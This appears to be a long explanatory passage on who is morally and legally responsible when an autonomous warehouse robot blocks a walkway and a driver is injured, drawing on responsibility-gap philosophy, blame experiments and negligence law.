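- H(X) is the entropy of *X*, a measure of how unpredictable it is: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each choice. A choice that goes each way half the time has an entropy of 1, and a completely predictable one has 0.
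- H(Y) is the entropy of the signal, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the signal and the choice taken together.
- H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left about the person's choice once the signal is known.

Reyes's share depends on how well an outsider could predict Reyes's actions from the alarm. If Reyes always follows the alarm, the outsider can predict them perfectly and Reyes's share is 0. If the alarm doesn't help the outsider at all, Reyes's share is 1.

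The settings of an experiment by Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, provide a worked example. An inspector accepts or rejects factory items, 40 per cent of which are defective. The weak alarm classifies 69 per cent of items correctly and the strong one 87 per cent. The inspector's own judgement is about as good as the weak alarm. If the inspector combines both sources of information perfectly, 1,000 items divide roughly as follows:

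| Signal and choice | Weak alarm | Strong alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Red, inspector rejects | 365 | 417 |
| Red, inspector accepts | 97 | 8 |
| Green, inspector rejects | 86 | 8 |
| Green, inspector accepts | 452 | 567 |

Dividing these counts by 1,000 gives the probabilities for the formula:

Weak alarm: (1.679 − 0.996) / 0.993 = 0.69

Strong alarm: (1.102 − 0.984) / 0.984 = 0.12

The inspector has the same job, skill and final say in both cases, but their share falls from 69 to 12 per cent because the alarm is better. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that the human contributes meaningfully.

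### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

To see whether people behave as the formula predicts, Douer and Meyer gave this task to 60 students. Each saw a rectangle on a screen, with a red or green signal, and had to judge from the rectangle's length whether the item was defective. Half of the students got good and bad lengths that were easier to tell apart, so they were more accurate. Everyone worked with both alarms and then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

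| Students | Alarm | Theoretical share (%) | Measured share (%) | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Weak | 69 | 77 | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Strong | 12 | 46 | 2.5 |
| More accurate | Weak | 87 | 85 | 4.9 |
| More accurate | Strong | 47 | 60 | 3.9 |

Behaviour differed most from theory when less accurate students used the strong alarm. They overestimated their own ability, overruled the alarm too often, and would have done better by simply obeying it. A larger human share of responsibility therefore does not always improve results.

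How responsible the students felt followed roughly the same pattern as their measured shares. But further analysis suggested that this feeling depended more on how good the alarm seemed than on what the students had contributed. A supervisor who thinks highly of a robot may feel less responsible for that reason alone.

In a second experiment, 30 less accurate students used the strong alarm at its earlier setting and at a new one that caught 99.6 per cent of defective items but also flagged 65 per cent of good ones. With the new setting, the theoretical share rose from 12 to 73 per cent, the measured share from 43 to 85 per cent, and felt responsibility from 2.3 to 4.2. A manufacturer that makes its robots send alerts at the slightest doubt therefore leaves much of the judging to the supervisor, who may also be looking after 11 other robots.

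These students had 30 seconds for each rectangle and nothing else to do, so their results don't predict how Reyes would perform. The model also leaves out time, so it can give the same share whether the robot waits for approval or acts unless somebody stops it, a difference that was crucial at dock 4. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a later demonstration of the model, calls its analysis an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

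### What the numbers leave out

The formula doesn't measure how good a person's contribution was, so a supervisor who ignored every alarm and decided by tossing a coin would score 100 per cent.

The calculation of Reyes's share also starts after somebody has chosen the goal, so it leaves out Nair's order and its 06:00 deadline, even though they affect which proposals Reyes has to judge. An investigator who calculated only that share would miss Nair's decision, which was the easiest to improve.

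None of these measures accounts for a person's duties. The visiting driver's choice of route passes the but-for test, just as Nair's order does, because the driver wouldn't have tripped on another route. The driver's degree of responsibility for the fall is therefore 1, even though visitors are supposed to walk in the walkway. Similarly, a share of 12 per cent wouldn't excuse Reyes for watching a film when the job was to answer alerts. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, and accept that moral judgements need both.

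The design of the system is missing too. Marsh chose the number of robots, and Cho's company chose the alarm's accuracy and the time allowed for a veto. These choices largely determine Reyes's share, so a low figure reflects them more than Reyes's own conduct. Douer and Meyer warn that people with little real influence may face unjustified liability, and they recommend the model for comparing designs. Marsh could use it this way before the first shift. If Reyes's expected share is close to zero, the company should either give Reyes better information, such as a separate camera view, or stop counting Reyes as a safeguard.

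Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts take design into account by drawing a causal graph that links the AI system to its developers, deployers and users, and adding evidence about how the system works. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. Evidence about safety features seems the most useful at dock 4, because a planner with no rule about walkways is direct evidence of what people failed to build in. Goal pursuit is a much weaker stand-in for intent, because the robot's pursuit of an empty dock doesn't show that Nair was willing to block a walkway. A note of what Nair knew about how the robot usually behaved would be far better evidence.

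## Judging moral responsibility

Blame depends on knowledge and control as well as causation, so what Priya Nair knew matters. At dock 4, no person chose the walkway, and nobody understood the robot's choice in time to change it. Some philosophers conclude that blaming anyone in cases like this would be unfair, which leaves a responsibility gap.

A harm can be nobody's fault without creating a responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a technician steering a Mars vehicle from Earth through a sandstorm, with a long signal delay. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. The pallet is more troubling because a worker who left it there would normally deserve blame.

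### The case for a gap

Matthias argues roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Operators normally get that control from the manual, which specifies how the machine will behave. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.
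3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the software will eventually minimise waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias adds that learning by trial and error requires errors, and that a human supervisor may know less than the machine or react too slowly.

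The third premise fits dock 4 only loosely, because the planner didn't have to learn anything that night to do something unexpected; a full rack was enough. But the argument still applies in a modified form, since neither Nair nor Daniel Cho's company could have predicted that pallet 7 would end up in that walkway.

The argument is weakest in its step from prediction to control. People can guard against blocked walkways without predicting each one, as with the wording of Nair's order. Matthias answers this kind of objection by saying that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. That is true of the individual failure, but people often have a duty to guard against failures they can predict only statistically. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points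 out that someone who chooses to use a device they know to be dangerous and random can be responsible for the harm it does.

Matthias also concedes, in a footnote, that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers. He calls this a different point, but it may be the most important one at dock 4.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each.

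| Candidate | Sparrow's reason for excluding them | The same reason at dock 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers | They may have disclosed the risk, and they can't control a machine that makes its own choices | Cho's company can use the first excuse only if it warned the warehouse |
| The officer who ordered the attack | The order didn't determine the machine's choice of target | Nair's order didn't determine where pallet 7 went, but it could have ruled out the floor |
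| The machine | It can't suffer, so nobody can punish it | The robot can't suffer either |

Sparrow then adds the premise that someone must be justly responsible for the people killed in war. If nobody can be, using such weapons is wrong. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer machines than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that an officer who fires artillery is responsible if a shell lands off target, because the officer took that risk. He thinks the same may hold for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He sees a responsibility gap only when a machine's actions come from its own ends. The robot at dock 4 looked for free floor space because Nair wanted the dock clear, so it was more like the artillery.

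People who set goals for others are often held responsible for the means they failed to rule out. Nair may therefore be responsible for the robot's aim to "find free floor", even though no person gave it that aim, because it was a means to Nair's goal.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by looking at the whole chain of command instead of searching for a single culprit. A warehouse has a similar chain. One objection is that sharing responsibility among many people can give each of them an excuse. The warehouse's role table is meant to prevent this.

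### Could the robot be responsible?

Few people in this debate think current robots can deserve blame. In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says autonomy alone is not enough for a machine to deserve blame. It would also have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions, which Hoffmann-Kolss doesn't believe today's systems do.

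Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest setting that question aside and giving some AI systems duties because it would be useful. They imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the program causes harm, a court could seize its funds, much as courts can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach.

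This might be sensible for machines that have no owner, but the robot at dock 4 has an owner, a manufacturer and a supervisor, all of whom the driver can find. Giving the robot duties of its own would add little, and it might let the warehouse company blame the robot.

### Acting through a supervised robot

Nyholm treats a self-driving car and the people who chose its goal as collaborators, with the people in charge. The car can pursue the goal and follow rules, but it does so for those people, who can stop or change it. He thinks that writers who see responsibility gaps everywhere have misunderstood what robots do.

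To show who is responsible in such a collaboration, Nyholm describes an adult who gets a child to help rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult starts the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary. The adult is responsible because he or she is in charge and is the only fully responsible agent. By the same reasoning, Nair and the others can't escape responsibility merely because the robot did the planning and lifting.

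This leaves the problem of choosing among the people. Nyholm offers five questions, which at dock 4 give different answers.

| Question | Answer at dock 4 |
|---|---|
| Who was supervising and controlling the robot? | Tom Reyes, under staffing arrangements made by Helen Marsh |
| Who could start it, take over or stop it? | Nair could start it, and Reyes could stop it if there was time |
| Whose preferences did it follow? | Nair's about the result, and mostly the manufacturer's about the method |
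| Who was best placed to observe it? | Reyes by camera, or anyone on the dock in person |
| Who understood roughly how it worked? | Cho's company, and the others as far as it had told them |

Nyholm also considers ownership and people's roles, but he doesn't rank the questions or claim to settle the hard cases. For dock 4, the third and fifth questions seem the most useful because they concern the manufacturer's choice of storage methods and what it told the warehouse about them.

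Critics can object that a robot isn't a collaborator, because it can clear a dock without sharing any intention with Nair, whereas two people who go for a walk together both intend to do so. They may be right, but that doesn't reopen the responsibility gap. If the robot is only an instrument, people can be responsible for it as they are for a guard dog. The trainer must prepare the dog properly and disclose its dangers, and the handler must keep it under reasonable control.

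A more serious difficulty is that operators with the formal power to stop a machine may be unable to use it in practice. After a fatal crash in 2016 involving its Autopilot system, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Google instead admitted "some responsibility" and promised better software when one of its test cars hit a bus that year. Nyholm uses the two cases to show that the responsible party can be an active supervisor or the company that monitors and updates the car.

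However, a supervisor who gets too little time to respond isn't in control of the accident. The manufacturer also can't update the software in time to prevent the accident with the first pallet, but an update could prevent a second one. If Cho's company learns that its robots block walkways and doesn't change the software, it becomes much more responsible for the next injury.

Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could arise if people completely lost control of their machines. His argument is about robots that somebody can still stop or change.

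### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give it two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. They adapt both from a theory of free will in which a person controls an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own.

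The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. One way to test this is to change the facts. A robot that tracks the reasons for keeping walkways clear would use a patch of floor in bay C, but not if somebody turned that patch into a walkway.

A robot can pass ordinary tests without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. Similarly, a warehouse robot might keep out of walkways all day only because it avoids people, then put a pallet in a walkway at 05:40, when nobody is there. A manager who had watched only the day shift would have had good reason to believe, wrongly, that the robot would always keep walkways clear.

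Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding, and this can easily fail to happen. In a military example, the programmers know their weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this is arguably a real responsibility gap.

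Dock 4 could have the same problem. Suppose Cho's engineers know the robot uses any free floor when the racks are full, but assume each customer will write rules about walkways. Marsh accepts responsibility for safety on the site, but thinks the robot stores pallets only in racks. The tracing condition fails because no one both knows where the robot will put pallets and accepts responsibility for safety.

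Someone may still deserve blame. Marsh could have asked what happens when the racks are full, and Cho could have told customers without being asked. If either had a duty to do so, their ignorance is part of what they did wrong and doesn't excuse them.

The idea of tracing supports this. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to pilots, who must check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let them do their job. Designers must make that check reasonably easy.

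Reyes therefore had a duty, before the alert arrived, to find out whether one person could supervise 12 robots and to tell Marsh if not. If Reyes complained and Marsh did nothing, Marsh is mainly responsible for the missed alert. If Reyes noticed the problem and kept quiet, Reyes shares the responsibility, but has less of it if complaining would have meant losing the job.

Nair wanted punctuality and the driver wanted a safe path, which raises the question of whose reasons the robot should track. The theory leaves this open by design, so people can agree on the condition and still disagree about whether a robot meets it. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give traffic rules priority over a driver's personal interpretation of them. The warehouse equivalent would be to put site safety rules above a shift leader's deadline.

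Meeting both conditions doesn't make an action right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it. That seems correct, because this control makes the commander so clearly guilty.

A company can also make tracking easier by changing the building. If the robot has trouble recognising a walkway, a raised kerb that it can't cross may work better than more training.

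### When everyone has done their job

So far, somebody at dock 4 could have done better. Suppose instead that Cho's company tested the robot thoroughly and disclosed the remaining risks, that Omar Said barred storage in walkways and kept the map up to date, that Nair wrote a careful order, and that Reyes had only three robots. A rare combination of glare and dust then makes the robot mistake the walkway for bay C, and the driver trips.

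Nobody seems to deserve blame for this. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be a special problem created by robots or an ordinary accident.

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates such a gap and sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. His view has some merit, because people can still demand an explanation, correct the robot and withdraw it from use. The objection is that correcting a robot isn't the same as blaming a wrongdoer. The driver may want somebody to blame, though that doesn't show that anybody is to blame. Danaher, whose work Nyholm discusses, calls the mismatch between the desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it a "retribution gap".

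Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* that those who worry about responsibility gaps need to specify when the gaps occur and why they would be bad. A natural answer is that companies will be careless if nobody is responsible for their robots. This worry is much stronger where a company neither has to pay for an injury nor loses customers over it, because these consequences, for example, can give it strong reasons to be careful even when nobody deserves blame.

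Sparrow also accepts that war will sometimes cause deaths for which nobody can justly be held responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths. By that standard, one freak misreading wouldn't make warehouse robots unacceptable, though a steady run of injuries that nobody could explain might.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) assumes that some responsibility gaps exist and asks whether people can close them by choice. Kiener argues that just as people can give permission simply by consenting, they can make themselves answerable for harm done by an AI system, even after the harm has happened. He rejects an earlier proposal that military commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance.

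Marsh could do this by telling the driver, "I will answer for what happened." Marsh would then owe the driver an honest explanation and a proper hearing, but wouldn't become guilty of anything. This seems a decent response to an accident, and better than sending the driver from one department to another. But a company could press a junior employee to volunteer. An offer from Reyes, who can't change the software or the staffing, would be worth much less to the driver than one from Marsh.

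In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), Danaher called Sparrow's argument the classic statement of the problem. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argued that some gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone, and making them can be a heavy burden. People sometimes shift this burden to others by passing them the choice. A machine could relieve everyone of it, but only if people accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

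A rescue robot that can reach only one of two trapped workers might be an example. Even then, someone has to decide how the robot should choose, and a company could use the responsibility gap to avoid defending that policy in public. Danaher's argument is therefore more plausible for the single terrible choice than for the policy behind it. It doesn't help at dock 4, because keeping the walkway clear would only have made a lorry late.

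### The moral crumple zone

People who are determined to find a responsible human may choose the wrong one. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Designers, managers and software share control of a complex system, but attention after an accident turns to the person nearest to it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, describes Elish's moral crumple zone as protecting the technological system at the human operator's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

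*Moral crumple zones*, an Observer newspaper column about the idea, gives three examples: the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver in Uber's Tempe crash. The Tempe case shows that someone can be careless and still take too much of the blame.

At dock 4, Reyes is the obvious person to hold responsible. "The supervisor failed to respond to the alert in time" would be a true sentence in an accident report, and readers might not think to ask how many robots Reyes was supervising or how long the alert lasted. Sparrow sees the same danger in the military, where holding the commanding officer responsible would ensure that someone is responsible but might be unjust to the officer.

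Any careless operator can also abuse the idea of a crumple zone by claiming to be a scapegoat. Testing other people in the same job helps to distinguish carelessness from scapegoating. Marsh could give the same 60-second alert to ten trained supervisors, each looking after 12 robots. If nine of them miss it, the main fault is in the job, but if nine stop the robot in time, Reyes has more to explain.

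Elish's idea is a warning about who tends to get blamed, but it isn't a full theory of who should be. An investigator still needs to find out what each person could have known and done.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine. They asked Americans recruited online to read about a car that kills a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, drives the car while a second monitors the first and can take over.

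In one kind of story, both drivers made a mistake. The first stayed on course towards the pedestrian, and the second failed to intervene. In the other, the first driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each caused the death. The two ratings were similar, so Awad and colleagues combined them. The table gives the average scores from the first study (786 participants) and the second (779 participants), which also included cars with a single driver.

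| Who made a mistake | Who drove and who monitored | Human's score, studies 1 and 2 | Machine's score, studies 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Human drove, machine monitored | 78 and 73 | 53 and 49 |
| Both | Machine drove, human monitored | 73 and 70 | 57 and 60 |
| Only the monitor | Human drove, machine monitored | 19 and 24 | 84 and 78 |
| Only the monitor | Machine drove, human monitored | 87 and 83 | 16 and 22 |

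When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

In the first study, two machines that made the same mistakes together each scored about 68 for blame, but a machine paired with a human scored only 53 or 57. Two human drivers each scored about 74, much the same as a human paired with a machine. The difference between humans and machines that shared a car therefore arose because participants blamed the machine less when its partner was human, not because they blamed the human more. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so the result can't be explained by a belief that the machine was less able.

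This partly supports Elish. It suggests that people blame a machine, and perhaps its manufacturer, less when a human supervises it, but not that they shift that blame to the supervisor. In the second study, half of the participants rated the car's manufacturer instead of the car itself.

In a third study, with 973 people, the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. The human and the machine got similar scores when neither saved the larger group, so the main result may not extend to moral dilemmas.

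In the second study, participants also blamed the passenger in a fully autonomous car, who could do nothing. The passenger scored about 30, perhaps because participants thought that getting into such a car means accepting some of the risk.

Later research partly supports these findings. The journal version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020, reached the same main conclusion. In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (Niek Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022), participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid a crash, but still mainly blamed the driver.

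Other experiments found that people judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers who made similar mistakes. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du (2022) found that people judged automation more harshly for causing a crash than they judged a human for causing one. In 2024 Qiyuan Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues linked blame to how capable people believe autonomous vehicles to be, whereas competence ratings had not explained the results in Awad's study.

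These results conflict less than they seem to, because Franklin, Liu and their colleagues compared a machine's mistake with a human's, while Awad and colleagues' main result concerns crashes that both contributed to. The evidence is mixed on whether people blame a machine more than a human for the same mistake when each acts alone. There is better evidence that a human who shares control with a machine gets most of the blame when both fail.

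If these findings apply to warehouses, people who hear about dock 4 will probably blame Reyes more than the robot. But the participants read short stories about a driver responsible for one car, with no information about staffing levels or a 60-second alert. The stories also had no manager like Marsh for them to blame.

### From blame to a fair judgement

Even a perfect survey of whom people blame would not establish who deserves blame. Participants in the 2022 driving study saw that the driver had less ability to avoid the crash but blamed the driver anyway. If control matters to responsibility, as it does on almost every position in this debate, their judgement needs a justification beyond the number of people who share it.

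For the original accident at dock 4, a fair judgement depends on facts like these:

| Person | Deserves more blame if | Deserves less blame if |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Cho | Cho knew that the robot used walkways and didn't warn customers | Cho's company tested the robot with full racks and disclosed the results |
| Helen Marsh | Supervisors had complained that 12 robots were too many | Realistic trials had shown that one person could cope |
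| Omar Said | Said could edit the standing rules and left out walkways | The manufacturer had locked the rules and Said had asked for access |
| Priya Nair | Nair had seen the robot block a walkway before | Nobody had told Nair that it stored pallets on the floor |
| Tom Reyes | Reyes was free to answer the alert and ignored it | Reyes was preventing another accident or had too little time |

Several of these people may deserve blame, and the order in which an investigator considers them could affect the judgment. Someone who starts with the unanswered alert may treat everything earlier as background. An investigator who first considers Cho's tests and Marsh's staffing decisions can more easily see how much Reyes could still have changed by 05:40.

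## When the operator or employer is at fault

To recover the $100,000 loss from someone at fault for the accident at dock 4, the injured driver would normally have to prove negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Judges in England and the United States developed broadly similar negligence rules, mostly in cases about people who did the dangerous thing themselves. No court appears to have ruled on whether a person who gave a robot only an end goal was negligent.

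In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by a senior judge, published a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It isn't law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* The new statement concludes that the ordinary law of negligence can cover harm by AI and that a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, a lawyer who advised on it.

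### The five elements of negligence

The driver has to prove all five of these against each defendant:

1. **Duty.** The defendant had to take care not to harm people in the driver's position. Someone whose work creates a physical danger for people nearby usually has this duty.
2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same job. A new supervisor has to meet the standard of a competent one.
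3. **Causation.** Without the breach, the harm would probably not have happened.
4. **Foreseeability.** A reasonable person could have foreseen harm of that kind, though not necessarily the exact accident.
5. **Damage.** The driver suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as an injury or lost wages. A near miss isn't enough.

Damage is easy to prove at dock 4, and duty probably is too, so most of the argument would be about the other three.

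For breach, American lawyers often use a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose an order without limits has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a blocked walkway on any night, one blocked walkway in 50 injures somebody, and each such injury costs $100,000. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $40 per robot per night, or $480 a night for Tom Reyes's 12 robots. The costs in the table are also invented.

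| Precaution | Cost per night | Expected loss it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Priya Nair adds a line about walkways to one robot's order | $1 | $40 |
| All 12 robots wait for approval before using the floor | $100 | $480 |
| The company hires three more supervisors, so that each has three robots | $900 | $480 |

On these figures, it was careless to let the robots use the floor without approval, but not to give Reyes 12 of them. The second conclusion would reverse if one accident in 100 were fatal and a court valued a life at $10 million, because the expected loss would double to about $960, slightly more than the extra supervisors would cost. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and English judges weigh the same factors without a formula. Still, it shows why the driver's lawyer should look for the cheapest precaution that would have worked.

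### Four claims at dock 4

Nair's order was careless only if a reasonable shift leader would have restricted where the pallets could go. That depends on what Nair knew or should have known about the robot's use of the floor. Not having read a manufacturer's warning is no excuse if reading such warnings was part of Nair's job. If nobody had passed the information on to Nair, the claim over the order probably fails because there was no breach of the duty of care.

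Nair might also argue that the robot's unexpected choice broke the chain of causation. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, discusses causation in *AI and the Law* (2025). According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the commission expects some defendants to argue that an unpredicted AI output was an intervening cause. If the order was careless because the robot might block a walkway, the argument is weak, since the accident is the danger Nair should have guarded against. It would be much stronger if the robot had done something nobody had reason to expect.

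Authorising the start was a separate act, with its own possible breaches. Failing to count the free rack slots might have been careless, but Nair isn't liable for it because, under the but-for test, counting them wouldn't have prevented the accident. The driver can prove that failing to check when visitors were due caused the accident if the list showed a driver arriving before 06:00 and a careful shift leader would have sent somebody to meet them. If somebody else had authorised the start, a court would judge that person on their own checks, and they could reasonably rely on Nair's order unless something was obviously missing from it.

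Reyes's case concerns a failure to act. The law seldom requires people to rescue strangers, but Reyes had accepted the job of stopping dangerous robots, so a court would probably find a duty. If a careful supervisor would have needed 63 seconds and Reyes had only 60, there was no breach. Watching a film would be a breach, but the driver would still have to prove that it affected the outcome. If Reyes had had only 20 seconds after the alert, even a supervisor looking straight at the screen would have been too late, because finding the camera, deciding and stopping the robot would still have taken about 33 seconds. The driver would then have to show that an attentive supervisor would have called Lena Fischer in time to move the pallet.

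The company acted through Helen Marsh when it gave Reyes 12 robots. It clearly owed the driver a duty, because it ran the site and had invited the driver in. Causation also looks promising for the driver. In the earlier staffing example, a supervisor with only three robots would have been free to help 82 per cent of the time, well above the civil standard of more likely than not. However, judges are wary of relying on statistics alone, so the driver would also want the log of what Reyes was doing at 05:40.

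Whittaker notes that if the evidence doesn't pass the but-for test, English courts may sometimes ask whether a breach "materially contributed" to the harm. That could help a driver who was hurt because several people failed at once.

Quite small changes to the facts would alter these answers:

| New fact | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Omar Said had told Nair that the robot couldn't use the floor | Nair could reasonably rely on this, so the claim moves to Said's mistake |
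| The visitor list was wrong | Checking it wouldn't have helped, so that claim over the start fails |
| The alert said only "plan changed" | Reyes has a better defence, and whoever chose the wording has a worse one |
| Robots had blocked the same walkway twice that month | The company can hardly call the harm unforeseeable |
| Realistic trials had shown that one person could handle 12 robots | The company has a much better defence on staffing |

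Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Because the robot works independently, Daniel Cho's company should expect to be a defendant alongside the warehouse.

### Why the employer usually pays

Nair and Reyes may not have $100,000, but the driver probably won't need to collect it from them. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for an employee's wrong if it is closely enough connected with the job. The company would owe the driver the money for Nair's careless order even if Marsh had chosen, trained and supervised Nair perfectly.

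This can seem unfair to a careful employer. The usual justification is that the company profits from the work and so should bear its risks. It can also buy insurance, spread the cost over its customers, and change how people work, none of which Reyes can do alone. The injured person benefits too, because their compensation doesn't depend on one employee's savings.

The employee remains liable in principle. An employer can sometimes try to recover the money from them, but this is rare in practice.

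If Reyes works for a remote supervision firm, that firm, rather than the warehouse, normally pays as the employer. The warehouse might still be liable if it controls Reyes's work closely enough, or if it was careless in choosing a firm that gives each person 12 robots. An organisation also keeps some duties even when someone else does the work. Whittaker gives the example of a National Health Service trust, which can't escape its duty to patients by blaming the developer of a faulty AI tool.

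An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has done something wrong. Someone injured by a pallet that a forklift driver carelessly left in a walkway has an obvious claim against the employer, but if a robot left it there, the injured person has to find a human whose carelessness led the robot to do so. Companies could therefore pay for fewer such accidents as robots take over more of the work.

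### Could the law treat the robot as an employee?

One proposal is to make a company liable for its robot as it is for its staff. Current English law doesn't allow this because AI isn't a legal person and so can't commit a wrong for which somebody else could be vicariously liable.

Calling the robot an "agent" doesn't help either. In law, an agent agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control, and owes that person loyalty. Mukherjee and Chang point out that an AI system can't enter such a relationship, even if engineers call it an agent.

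A legislature that wanted to use the employee analogy would have to decide whether to attribute the robot's wrong to the company or only its conduct. The robot could commit a wrong only if it had legal duties to break. If the law attributed only conduct, the robot would not need duties, intentions or money of its own. The law would treat the company as if it had put pallet 7 in the walkway itself, and a court would ask whether a careful worker would have done that.

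In the earlier example, glare and dust misled the robot. No employee was careless, so the driver recovers nothing under ordinary vicarious liability. Attributing the robot's conduct to the company would make the company liable if a careful worker would have recognised the walkway.

It is difficult to decide whether to judge the robot against a person or against other robots. A robot may be much better than a person at avoiding collisions but much worse at recognising worn paint. A human standard would make the company pay for mistakes that no available robot could avoid, which comes close to liability without fault. But if the robot is compared with other robots, the driver would get no compensation whenever they all share a weakness. For warehouses, the human standard seems better, because the company chose to replace a person who would have seen the walkway.

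Making the robot a legal person would be a bigger change. Mukherjee and Chang review the arguments on both sides. Katherine Forrest, a former US federal judge, has made a case for giving advanced AI some legal personhood. Alicia Lai has proposed something like a limited company, in which the AI would have to carry insurance and its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission didn't adopt the idea.

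Critics including Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warn that people could use an electronic person as a shield, leaving the victim with a claim against a machine that has no money and that nobody can punish. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Law Commission called AI personhood a "perhaps radical" option and noted that someone would have to devise a way to punish an AI that committed a crime. Legal Cheek reports that the commission also thought current systems might not be advanced enough to justify it.

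The critics' argument is stronger in the dock 4 example. Compulsory insurance would help the driver, but a legislature can require the warehouse company to buy it without making the robot a legal person.

### Tracing fault through what the robot did

Mukherjee and Chang would use their causal graph to trace fault through the robot instead of making it a legal person. Each arrow from a person or company to the AI system gets a heavy, moderate or light weight according to how much that contribution should matter legally.

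A user's share of the responsibility depends largely on what the user knew. If a naive user gives an ordinary instruction to a badly designed system, the user's share is small and most of the responsibility goes to the developer. A user who knows the system's weakness and exploits it has a large share. Nair would be close to the naive user if nobody had mentioned floor storage. A shift leader who knew the racks were full, and counted on the robot to find floor space somewhere, would be closer to the user who exploits a known weakness.

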